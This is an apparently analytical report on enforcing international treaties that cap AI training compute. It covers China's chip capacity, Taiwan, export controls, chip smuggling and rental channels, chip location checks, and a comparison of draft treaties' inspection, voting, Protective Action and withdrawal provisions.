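Others are more optimistic about China. 聯合新聞網 reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind and that the real problem is production capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the performance gap will be three to four years until at least 2030. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has moved up one of its next chips by three quarters, to early 2027.

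Huawei's total output matters more for enforcement than its market share. If Huawei put a tenth of its 2026 production into one cluster, the cluster would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four and a half months. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. Production monitoring would therefore have to cover plants inside China, which foreign governments cannot enter or shut down without China's consent.

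Diverting chips from one of those plants would probably be easier than building a secret one. An Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and a standard wafer holds roughly 140 such dies. If a third of the dies worked, 850 wafers would yield about 20,000 chips, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 3% of one month's advanced production in China, which was about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. The success rate is a guess, but the diversion would be small even if the rate were much lower. Tracking memory would help catch it, though less so for the Ascend version that uses ordinary memory, which CXMT makes in large quantities for other products. That version is better suited to answering users' questions than to training, so a violator would lose some training performance by avoiding HBM.

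### Taiwan

Any scheme to track AI chips depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, and most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that Taiwan also signed.

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could treat AI as it treats nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar declaration about AI and open its chip plants to inspectors without signing anything as a state.

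The nuclear precedent shows that the legal form can work, but it is less reassuring about compliance. Taiwan secretly pursued nuclear weapons for years while under inspection. It ended the program in 1988 under American pressure, after one of its own scientists informed the CIA.

The draft's rules for chipmaking equipment would also need a special provision for Taiwan. Article VI sets a presumption against selling such equipment to states outside the agreement, which would cut TSMC off from ASML's machines if it applied to Taiwan. If Taiwan counted as a party, the Executive Council would have to approve each sale by consensus, so Beijing could block new machines for the factories that make America's chips, and Washington could block machines for China. Both governments might accept these vetoes if they wanted to freeze chip production, but Taiwan, whose economy depends on the factories, would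 have no vote.

### How more states become capable

More than two states will be capable if the compute needed for a given model keeps falling. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days takes about 58,000 H100-equivalents. The table assumes that the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, as described earlier, and that each H100-equivalent costs about $45,000, as at Google's Omaha site.

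| Years from now | H100-equivalents to match Grok 4 in 100 days | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58,000 | $2.6 billion |
| 1 | 19,000 | $880 million |
| 2 | 6,500 | $290 million |
| 3 | 2,200 | $97 million |

By the third year, most middle-sized countries and many companies could afford the cost. In Oye's terms, an agreement that began with two players would then have dozens.

Newcomers could also start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are roughly four months behind the best closed ones. A cap would stop companies from training and publishing new models above it, so the open models would stop improving while still about that far behind. A state that ignored the limit on further training could then build on them with far less compute than their developers used.

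### Who controls the supply

The United States and its partners control all the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain. They could refuse to supply a country that was trying to build its first frontier cluster, and that country would have nowhere else to buy comparable chips in large numbers. Controlling the chokepoints is therefore an effective way to keep the number of capable states small.

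Cutting off chip supplies works less well against states that are already capable, because the chips they have keep working for several years. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the U.S. government broke the limit, the chips it needed would already be in the country.

The United States would also have to help impose the penalty on itself. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control the other chokepoints, and their governments could block sales of machines, dies and memory to the United States. But all three rely on American military protection, so they would be very reluctant to do it. Scher and colleagues would allow states with particular leverage over AI development to join the Executive Council, which could give these governments more influence. However, every new member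 would have a veto, making it harder to order inspections.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. However, Washington has already used much of its leverage over that supply, for example by barring the three leading memory makers from selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. It cannot threaten to cut off sales that have already stopped. An agreement could restore the threat by allowing some sales again as a reward for compliance, though each chip sold would also shorten China's breakout time.

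The restrictions have also given China a reason to build a separate supply chain. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網. The plan depends partly on getting many more working chips from each wafer, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes SMIC's failure rate as a continuing problem. China is also unlikely to have its own EUV machines soon, since analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 expect it to need at least ten years to catch up with today's technology. If the expansion succeeds even partly, foreign suppliers will have less influence over China, and inspectors will have more Chinese factories to monitor.

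## Could denying chips restrain states that do not sign?

A limit on AI training binds only the states that accept it. If the leading countries stop and another does not, that country may build the forbidden system instead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a pause that included China would gain a couple of years.

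A state that has not signed breaks no promise by training a large model. Inspectors have no right to visit it, and the penalties for cheating do not apply. The main concern is that it could finish training while the limit is still in force. Supply denial (refusing it chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing) could lengthen the time it needs.

### What Article VI offers and refuses

Article VI of the MIRI draft sets different trade rules for members and outsiders.

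| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only if the technical body authorizes it |

The draft is stricter about equipment because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds a chip industry with imported machines and then leaves. The council could also limit the number of AI chips produced each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly, so that no member could stockpile them for a breakout.

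These rules give states a reason to join. Members can buy chips and run existing AI models on them under supervision, while non-members cannot legally buy them. A country with no company near the frontier would lose almost nothing by accepting a training cap, so joining should be an easy choice.

Two parts of the draft weaken this incentive. Limiting production leaves fewer chips to reward members with, and outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries. Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban outsiders from renting chips, and even from using AI models online. That would make staying out less attractive, but it would also give outsiders more reason to acquire unmonitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only this one considers restricting outsiders' cloud access.

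### What earlier supply bans achieved

Scher and colleagues cite two groups of suppliers as precedents. One is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Communist bloc from 1950 to 1994. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing, though its planned economy may explain this as much as the controls do. Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

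The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members published common export rules in 1978. The rules probably slowed Pakistan down, but it still managed to buy parts for uranium enrichment from European companies, and it tested bombs in 1998.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made it more valuable to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five recognized nuclear powers. In 2008 they made another exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. India was a large market and a partner the United States wanted, so it got much of the benefit of the treaty without signing.

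The most encouraging precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties banned imports of those chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits these trade restrictions with getting states to join. The restrictions discouraged production from moving to countries outside the treaty, and they made staying out more costly each time another country joined, until nearly every country preferred to be inside. Membership became universal in 2009, and the parties rarely had to impose the restrictions.

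Other developments helped the Montreal Protocol's trade ban bring countries in. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and in 1990 rich countries created a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI agreement would have one advantage over the Protocol, because many countries could make the ozone-destroying chemicals and very few can make frontier chips. Its disadvantage is that some governments might expect to gain more from staying out. No government expected ozone-destroying chemicals to help it dominate the world, but one that expects this from superintelligence might accept a long trade ban.

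### What American controls have done to China

The United States has tried to deny China advanced chips since October 7, 2022. The original rule covered certain advanced chips and computers containing them, as described in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. NVIDIA responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections, and BIS restricted those a year after the original rule. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

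Chinese developers are short of chips. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. The article also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to NVIDIA's.

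The size of the controls' effect is uncertain because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. They seem to have limited China's capabilities much less than its compute, since the best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. One likely reason is that followers learn from the leader. If the signatories of an agreement stopped advancing, outsiders would have less to learn from them, so a chip shortage would probably slow an outsider more than it slows Chinese companies today.

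But the American controls needed to achieve less than an agreement would. The United States wants to stay ahead, so slowing China is enough as long as American companies keep advancing. Signatories to a cap would stop advancing, so even a slow outsider would eventually pass them.

#### Smuggling

Scher and colleagues' estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled is still very rough, and court cases show only that the trade is large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also describes a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia.

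A US senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a 2026 news report. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million would buy about 3,300 H100s. The bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to.

#### The H200 licenses

The United States then loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the H200, a more advanced relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The next month BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to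 China* (2026).

About ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips by May, but Beijing held them back. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the Chinese government worried about hidden vulnerabilities, partly because the chips had to pass through American territory. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, and China's planning agency was approving each purchase individually.

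NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion in sales of these licensed products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington never approved sales of Blackwell, the more advanced generation that followed.

Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales, since $2.4 billion would pay for only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. If the report is right, chips with about two thirds of the computing speed of everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026 are already on Chinese territory.

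Under Article VI a single government could not relax the rule this easily, because the technical body would have to authorize each sale. But the H200 decision shows how quickly a government's view on denying chips can change when its companies want to sell them.

#### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS used to treat this as outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion among chip analysts, Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

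A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its numbers. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

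The rule can reach chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator of a foreign data center needs authorization if it starts renting them to a restricted customer. The operator would obey mainly to keep buying American chips. The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

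The table shows how much computing each of these channels could provide, assuming the same speed per chip as before and all the chips working together.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental just under the license limit | 750 | 15 days | 42 years |
| One $100 million smuggling deal | 3,300 | 3.5 days | 9.6 years |
| DeepSeek's reported Huawei allocation | 8,000 at most | 1.4 days | 4 years |
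| One company's H200s on the mainland | 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 28 minutes | 19 days |

Each channel could supply enough compute to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within about two weeks. Only the Hong Kong stock would threaten a cap of 10^27 quickly, although a buyer could combine several of the others. The rental limit applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a customer might stay under it by renting from several unconnected providers and training across them.

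### Can a chip reveal where it is?

One way to find diverted chips is to have a server at a known place send each chip a message, which the chip answers with a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that comes back within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. A chip that stops answering also raises suspicion. However, the delay would not show whether a chip was in Hong Kong or just across the border in the mainland city of Shenzhen.

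The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some way of checking whether chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, quotes the bill's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under that text, "periodic" audits at the buyer's site could be enough to comply, and Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move chips beforehand. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement on exports, so it would not cover most chips already abroad.

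The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

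On November 30 NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use NVIDIA's location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That weakens the objection that tracking chips' locations isn't feasible. Congress may add the Chip Security Act and related bills to its annual defense bill. The head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of them pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

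Location checks would help track chips as they move between members of an agreement and show suppliers which buyers were passing chips to outsiders, but they would not stop a smuggled chip from working.

### A small state, a rich buyer and China

Denying chips works best against a small state with no chip industry. Such a state might smuggle in 1,000 H100s and break a low cap within weeks, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would take it decades. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could in about 14 months match a 10^27 FLOP run that used today's algorithms. Denial would therefore protect a short pause much better than a permanent cap.

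A *rich buyer* could afford 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass 10^27 FLOP within four months. It cannot make its own chips, so denial would work only if suppliers refused to sell before it had bought enough. A long public negotiation would give it time to stock up.

The United States has twice tried to ration chips to such countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave close allies nearly unlimited access, gave China and other arms-embargoed countries none, and set national quotas for dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that companies in the quota countries could get far more chips by meeting American security conditions. This resembled Article VI, except that one government was in charge. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

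According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the replacement requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American-linked buyers. It also requires them for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved companies. A rich buyer that mainly wants chips for ordinary services would probably join an agreement to get them. A buyer that wants its own frontier model would join only if it thought the denial of chips would last, and India's nuclear exception gives it a reason to wait.

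China is much harder to restrain because it already has chips and makes more. It holds roughly a tenth of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.7 million. If China put a tenth of those into one cluster, it could pass 10^27 FLOP in 68 days. Refusing new sales would not stop that run. It would matter only as those chips wore out, and by then Huawei could have replaced many of them.

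Denying a state chips may also speed up the growth of its own chip industry, which would make denial ineffective. American officials eventually concluded that selling H200s could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The evidence for this is mixed. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, years before the controls, and it restricted H200 imports when Washington allowed them. American sales evidently did not make Beijing give up that goal, though the controls may have made the goal more urgent.

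Denying China chipmaking equipment should hold it back for longer than denying it chips. The MATCH Act, a bill, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking machines. These machines need regular servicing, so restricting maintenance could reduce what existing factories produce, whereas an NVIDIA chip keeps working without NVIDIA's help.

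China can also retaliate in ways that a small state cannot. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, and it could also restore its controls on rare earths, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Signatories would have to be willing to endure such retaliation for as long as the limit lasted.

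Renewed chip sales may also be worth less to China as a reward for signing than American officials assume. Chinese companies were allowed to buy H200s, but Beijing kept most of those chips off the mainland. An offer that also included chipmaking equipment would be more tempting, but much more dangerous if China later left the agreement.

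## What do the published draft treaties say about enforcement?

Only three of the published proposals contain articles that governments could sign. The first, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has fourteen short articles. The second, the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The third, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same fifteen articles as the MIRI agreement and much of the same wording, but it gives power to different countries. The other proposals describe what an agreement should contain without drafting it.

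### A cap with little behind it

Miotti's and MIRI's drafts both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, but Miotti's is stricter in that it also bans possessing and using any system above the cap. That ban would have shut down GPT-4 in 2023, whereas the MIRI draft lets companies keep running the models they already have.

The enforcement provisions are mostly promises to negotiate. Each government would report the size and location of its large concentrations of chips. The parties would accept that independent evaluators need some way to investigate inside their borders, and would negotiate a protocol for those investigations and the creation of an agency to verify compliance. Until those talks succeeded, nobody outside a country would check its reports. The failed talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention suggest that a promise to negotiate offers little assurance.

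The treaty contains no penalties. A government that suspected a person or group of building a highly dangerous system would tell the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. Governments that disagreed about the treaty would settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

One useful article requires each government to write an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the cap, and to test the plan regularly. This would help against a company or a criminal group, but not against a government that was itself breaking the treaty, since that government would not use its plan.

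The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second country ratifies it, even if neither the United States nor China has ratified. Two countries with no frontier developers could therefore bring a compute cap into force without restraining anyone close to exceeding it.

### Plans without articles

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the technical measures in eight proposals: the MIRI agreement, *A Narrow Path*, the plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and four studies of verification. They conclude that the proposals concentrate more on keeping known facilities within the rules than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

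Their tables support this only partly. They record 120 cases of a proposal including a type of measure, of which 56 concern known facilities, 34 new chips and 30 hidden sites. But the tables list 15 types of measure for known facilities and only 8 for hidden sites, so on average each type appears in almost the same number of the eight proposals (3.73 for known facilities and 3.75 for hidden sites). The tables also count challenge inspections as a measure for known facilities, although the MIRI draft would use them at suspected secret sites.

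Individual proposals have clearer gaps. Aguirre's plan relies on a register of chips, tracking of chip production and mathematical proof of what a training run did. It includes no on-site inspectors and no method of searching for hidden sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues include inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections, but no way to work out where inspectors should go. *A Narrow Path* includes ways to search for hidden sites using satellites, aircraft and electricity-use data, but it does not track chips from the factory.

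All three plans would use the chips themselves to stop violations. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose remote off-switches, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that run only with a valid license. *A Narrow Path* also calls, in the second of its three phases, for international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties and institutions out of their comparison, and their analysis does not cover what happens after a violation is detected. They leave for later work the questions of who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how the parties would settle disputes.

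*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. The parties would pause AI if AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, determined that risks such as loss of control had become unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*).

A conditional treaty should be easier to sign, because it requires a pause only if things go badly. But it postpones the hardest argument until the parties are closest to a dangerous system and most tempted to continue. Institutes in two rival countries could test the same model and disagree, and each government would have a reason to favor the result that suited it.

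Scher and colleagues also object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections than they propose.

The 2026 publications added more argument than treaty text. In June, Miotti called for an agreement prohibiting superintelligence in an essay for Persuasion, *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, and warned that within a few years the resources needed to build a superintelligence might be too small to monitor. In July, Scher and colleagues published a version of their report in conference proceedings, without the appendices that contain the treaty articles.

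### Two votes or fifteen

The two MIRI-related treaties differ mainly in who makes the decisions. Scher and colleagues create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, with a technical body under it. The If Anyone Builds It version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, a council of 15 and a technical staff.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
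|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The United States and China, which can add others | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two years |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Both members must agree | 8 votes out of 15 |
| Approving a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both sign | Approval follows automatically if the agency does not reply within 30 days, though it can extend the period |
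| Finding that a state broke the rules | Both members must agree | Majority vote |
| Changing the cap | The technical body, unless either member vetoes it | Majority vote |
| Amending the treaty | Both members must agree, and other parties have no vote | No party may object |
| Paying for it | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on UN contributions |

Scher and colleagues say the council has two members because the United States and China lead in AI, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve changes. The drawback is that either country can block almost anything.

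The head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A member that wants a weaker limit can therefore veto each reduction while better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained under the same cap.

The veto over training runs could also make complying with the agreement worth less, because a rival could block work that the agreement allows. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. China could thus hold up a permitted run in the United States or France. The technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but either council member can veto the exemption.

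The technical body must also pass everything it learns, including other countries' declarations and inspection results, to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that would make the other countries more reluctant to open their sites. The agency in the If Anyone Builds It version would share information about a declared training run only if it decided that the run broke the treaty.

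The United States and China would probably find the two-member council much easier to accept than a body that could outvote them. The parties accept continuous monitoring at declared sites when they join, so the veto doesn't stop it. The veto matters most at undeclared sites.

### An inspection right that nobody used

Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. In their commentary, they quote the part of the convention that lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, but leave out the end of the sentence, which gives the requesting member a right to have inspectors go there without delay.

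That right is hard to block. The convention's 41-member council can stop an inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all members, at least 31, agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision.

The *If Anyone Builds It* version has a much weaker rule because starting an inspection takes a vote. An accused government with a seat on the council could escape an inspection if seven other members voted no or abstained. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could escape one without any other member's help.

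In other respects the AI drafts are stricter. The chemical convention lets a host keep inspectors out of a site for up to about five days after it receives notice, while the AI drafts allow 24 hours after the council's decision. The convention also lets the host protect secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. Logging off computers hides business files at a chemical plant, but at a data center it would hide the activity that inspectors had come to check, so an AI agreement could not copy this rule.

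Both AI drafts require the accused government to approve the members of the inspection team. The technical body would work with governments to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent disputes when inspectors arrive. But neither draft covers what happens if a government rejects most of the names in advance.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so the council never had one to stop. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Members relied on other kinds of investigation and suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, about four years after some of the attacks.

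Governments probably held back because a request that uncovers no violation embarrasses the accuser and may prompt a request in return. The AI drafts address part of this problem by letting their councils act on the technical staff's analysis, so no government has to make the accusation.

The United States also weakened the convention at home, with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility on national security grounds. A voting rule can't force a powerful state to admit inspectors, but it can determine whether a refusal is legal. A government that keeps inspectors out is openly violating the chemical convention, whereas under the MIRI agreement the United States or China could legally keep them out by voting no.

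The MIRI agreement could fix this without a larger council. The short-notice inspections under the INF missile treaty needed no vote, and inspections of suspected sites could also go ahead without one. If the United States and China could each order ten of the 20 yearly inspections on the other's territory, neither could block all of them.

### From a complaint to an attack

Under both drafts, an accused government has five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help. The council can then collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or order an inspection. Neither draft sets a deadline for the council's ruling, whereas the Iran deal had a time limit for every stage of a dispute.

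If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what both drafts call Protective Actions, but it is not required to do any of these. The drafts do require each government to punish its own researchers for doing banned research, so an individual faces a more certain penalty than a state does.

In the MIRI agreement, a finding also needs consensus, and no article requires an accused member to step aside, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The agreement would work much better against other countries, because the two governments could jointly order an inspection and call for sanctions without any other country's vote.

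Article XII of both drafts lets any party take Protective Actions against a state or group without a vote if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Under the MIRI agreement, China could attack a suspicious warehouse in Nevada without American consent, although it would need that consent to inspect the warehouse.

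The article requires any action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first, except in an emergency. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

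Under these conditions, a government could call almost any discovery an emergency, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the cap in 28 hours. The drafts also treat any unauthorized breach of the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Even a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could therefore count as grounds for an attack, though with 2023 methods it would produce a model weaker than GPT-4. The requirement of proportionality might rule out such an attack, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate.

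The council reviews each action afterwards. In the MIRI agreement, an American or Chinese attacker could block an unfavorable verdict. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a majority of the 15 members could condemn the attack and report to the conference. Under both drafts, the other parties agree in advance not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions, but the target would probably dispute that the action met them.

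Scher and colleagues reply that states would act against such a threat whatever a treaty allowed, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and helps prevent abuse. This is a fair argument for preferring Article XII to a treaty that does not mention the use of force, but it does not justify requiring fewer votes for an attack than for an inspection.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII cites the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognizes that right when an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack. The Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. Members might be able to consent to actions against themselves, but not against a state that never signed.

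Force has been part of this proposal since its early versions. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) discussed sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as responses to a violation. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal posted on a discussion forum, adds milder steps. An international organization would control computing resources and models, and could cut off a violator's access to them. States could use collective off-switches, and would intervene alone only in extreme cases. Those steps would work faster than trade sanctions, but only if states had already put enough of their computing under outside control.

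### The terms for leaving

All three drafts let a government withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a condition also found in several arms control treaties. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice and a statement of the events. The two later drafts require 12 months' notice.

The later drafts also attach a much heavier condition, requiring the departing state to destroy its monitored AI chips and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to outside control during the notice period. After it leaves, the state remains a legitimate target for Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties.

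If the United States has 72% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it would have to give up about 12 million, worth roughly $370 billion at $30,000 each. A government that planned to race would surely keep them. The condition might still be useful, because a government that announced its departure and kept its chips would reveal to the others that it intended to race.

The two-member council also creates a problem if the United States withdraws. The United States would keep its veto during the notice period, including over where its own chips went. After it left, China would be the only remaining founding member.

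Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers but do not adopt them. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's clusters. New chips could be designed to need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also place key data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. The concern is that a state outside the agreement could acquire enough chips for a frontier run and start building a data center, which it might finish in as little as four months. A member that had to give 12 months' notice could still be bound by the agreement for eight months after its rival's site was ready. Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the paper cites.

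The right notice period depends on what the other members can do about the outsider. If they can track its chips or stop its project, 12 months gives them time to deal with a departing member as well. Otherwise, a long notice period puts the members that obey it at a disadvantage. The four-month figure is based on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's buildup.

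A treaty could also omit a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members normally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. However, a government that wants to leave and can't may cheat instead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that this would happen easily if nobody could switch off a member's chips.

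The paper also proposes a way to relax the cap. After a fixed period, a new organization would specify the conditions for safe development, and members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Ending the agreement on a fixed date would be simpler, but developers who expected it to lapse would use the time to prepare to race, so the agreement might also have to limit those preparations.

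Miotti would let the future agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superhuman AI safely. The MIRI agreement has no end date, and raising its cap requires both council members to acquiesce.

### Which components each draft supplies

| Proposal | Rules | Monitoring | Response to a violation | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
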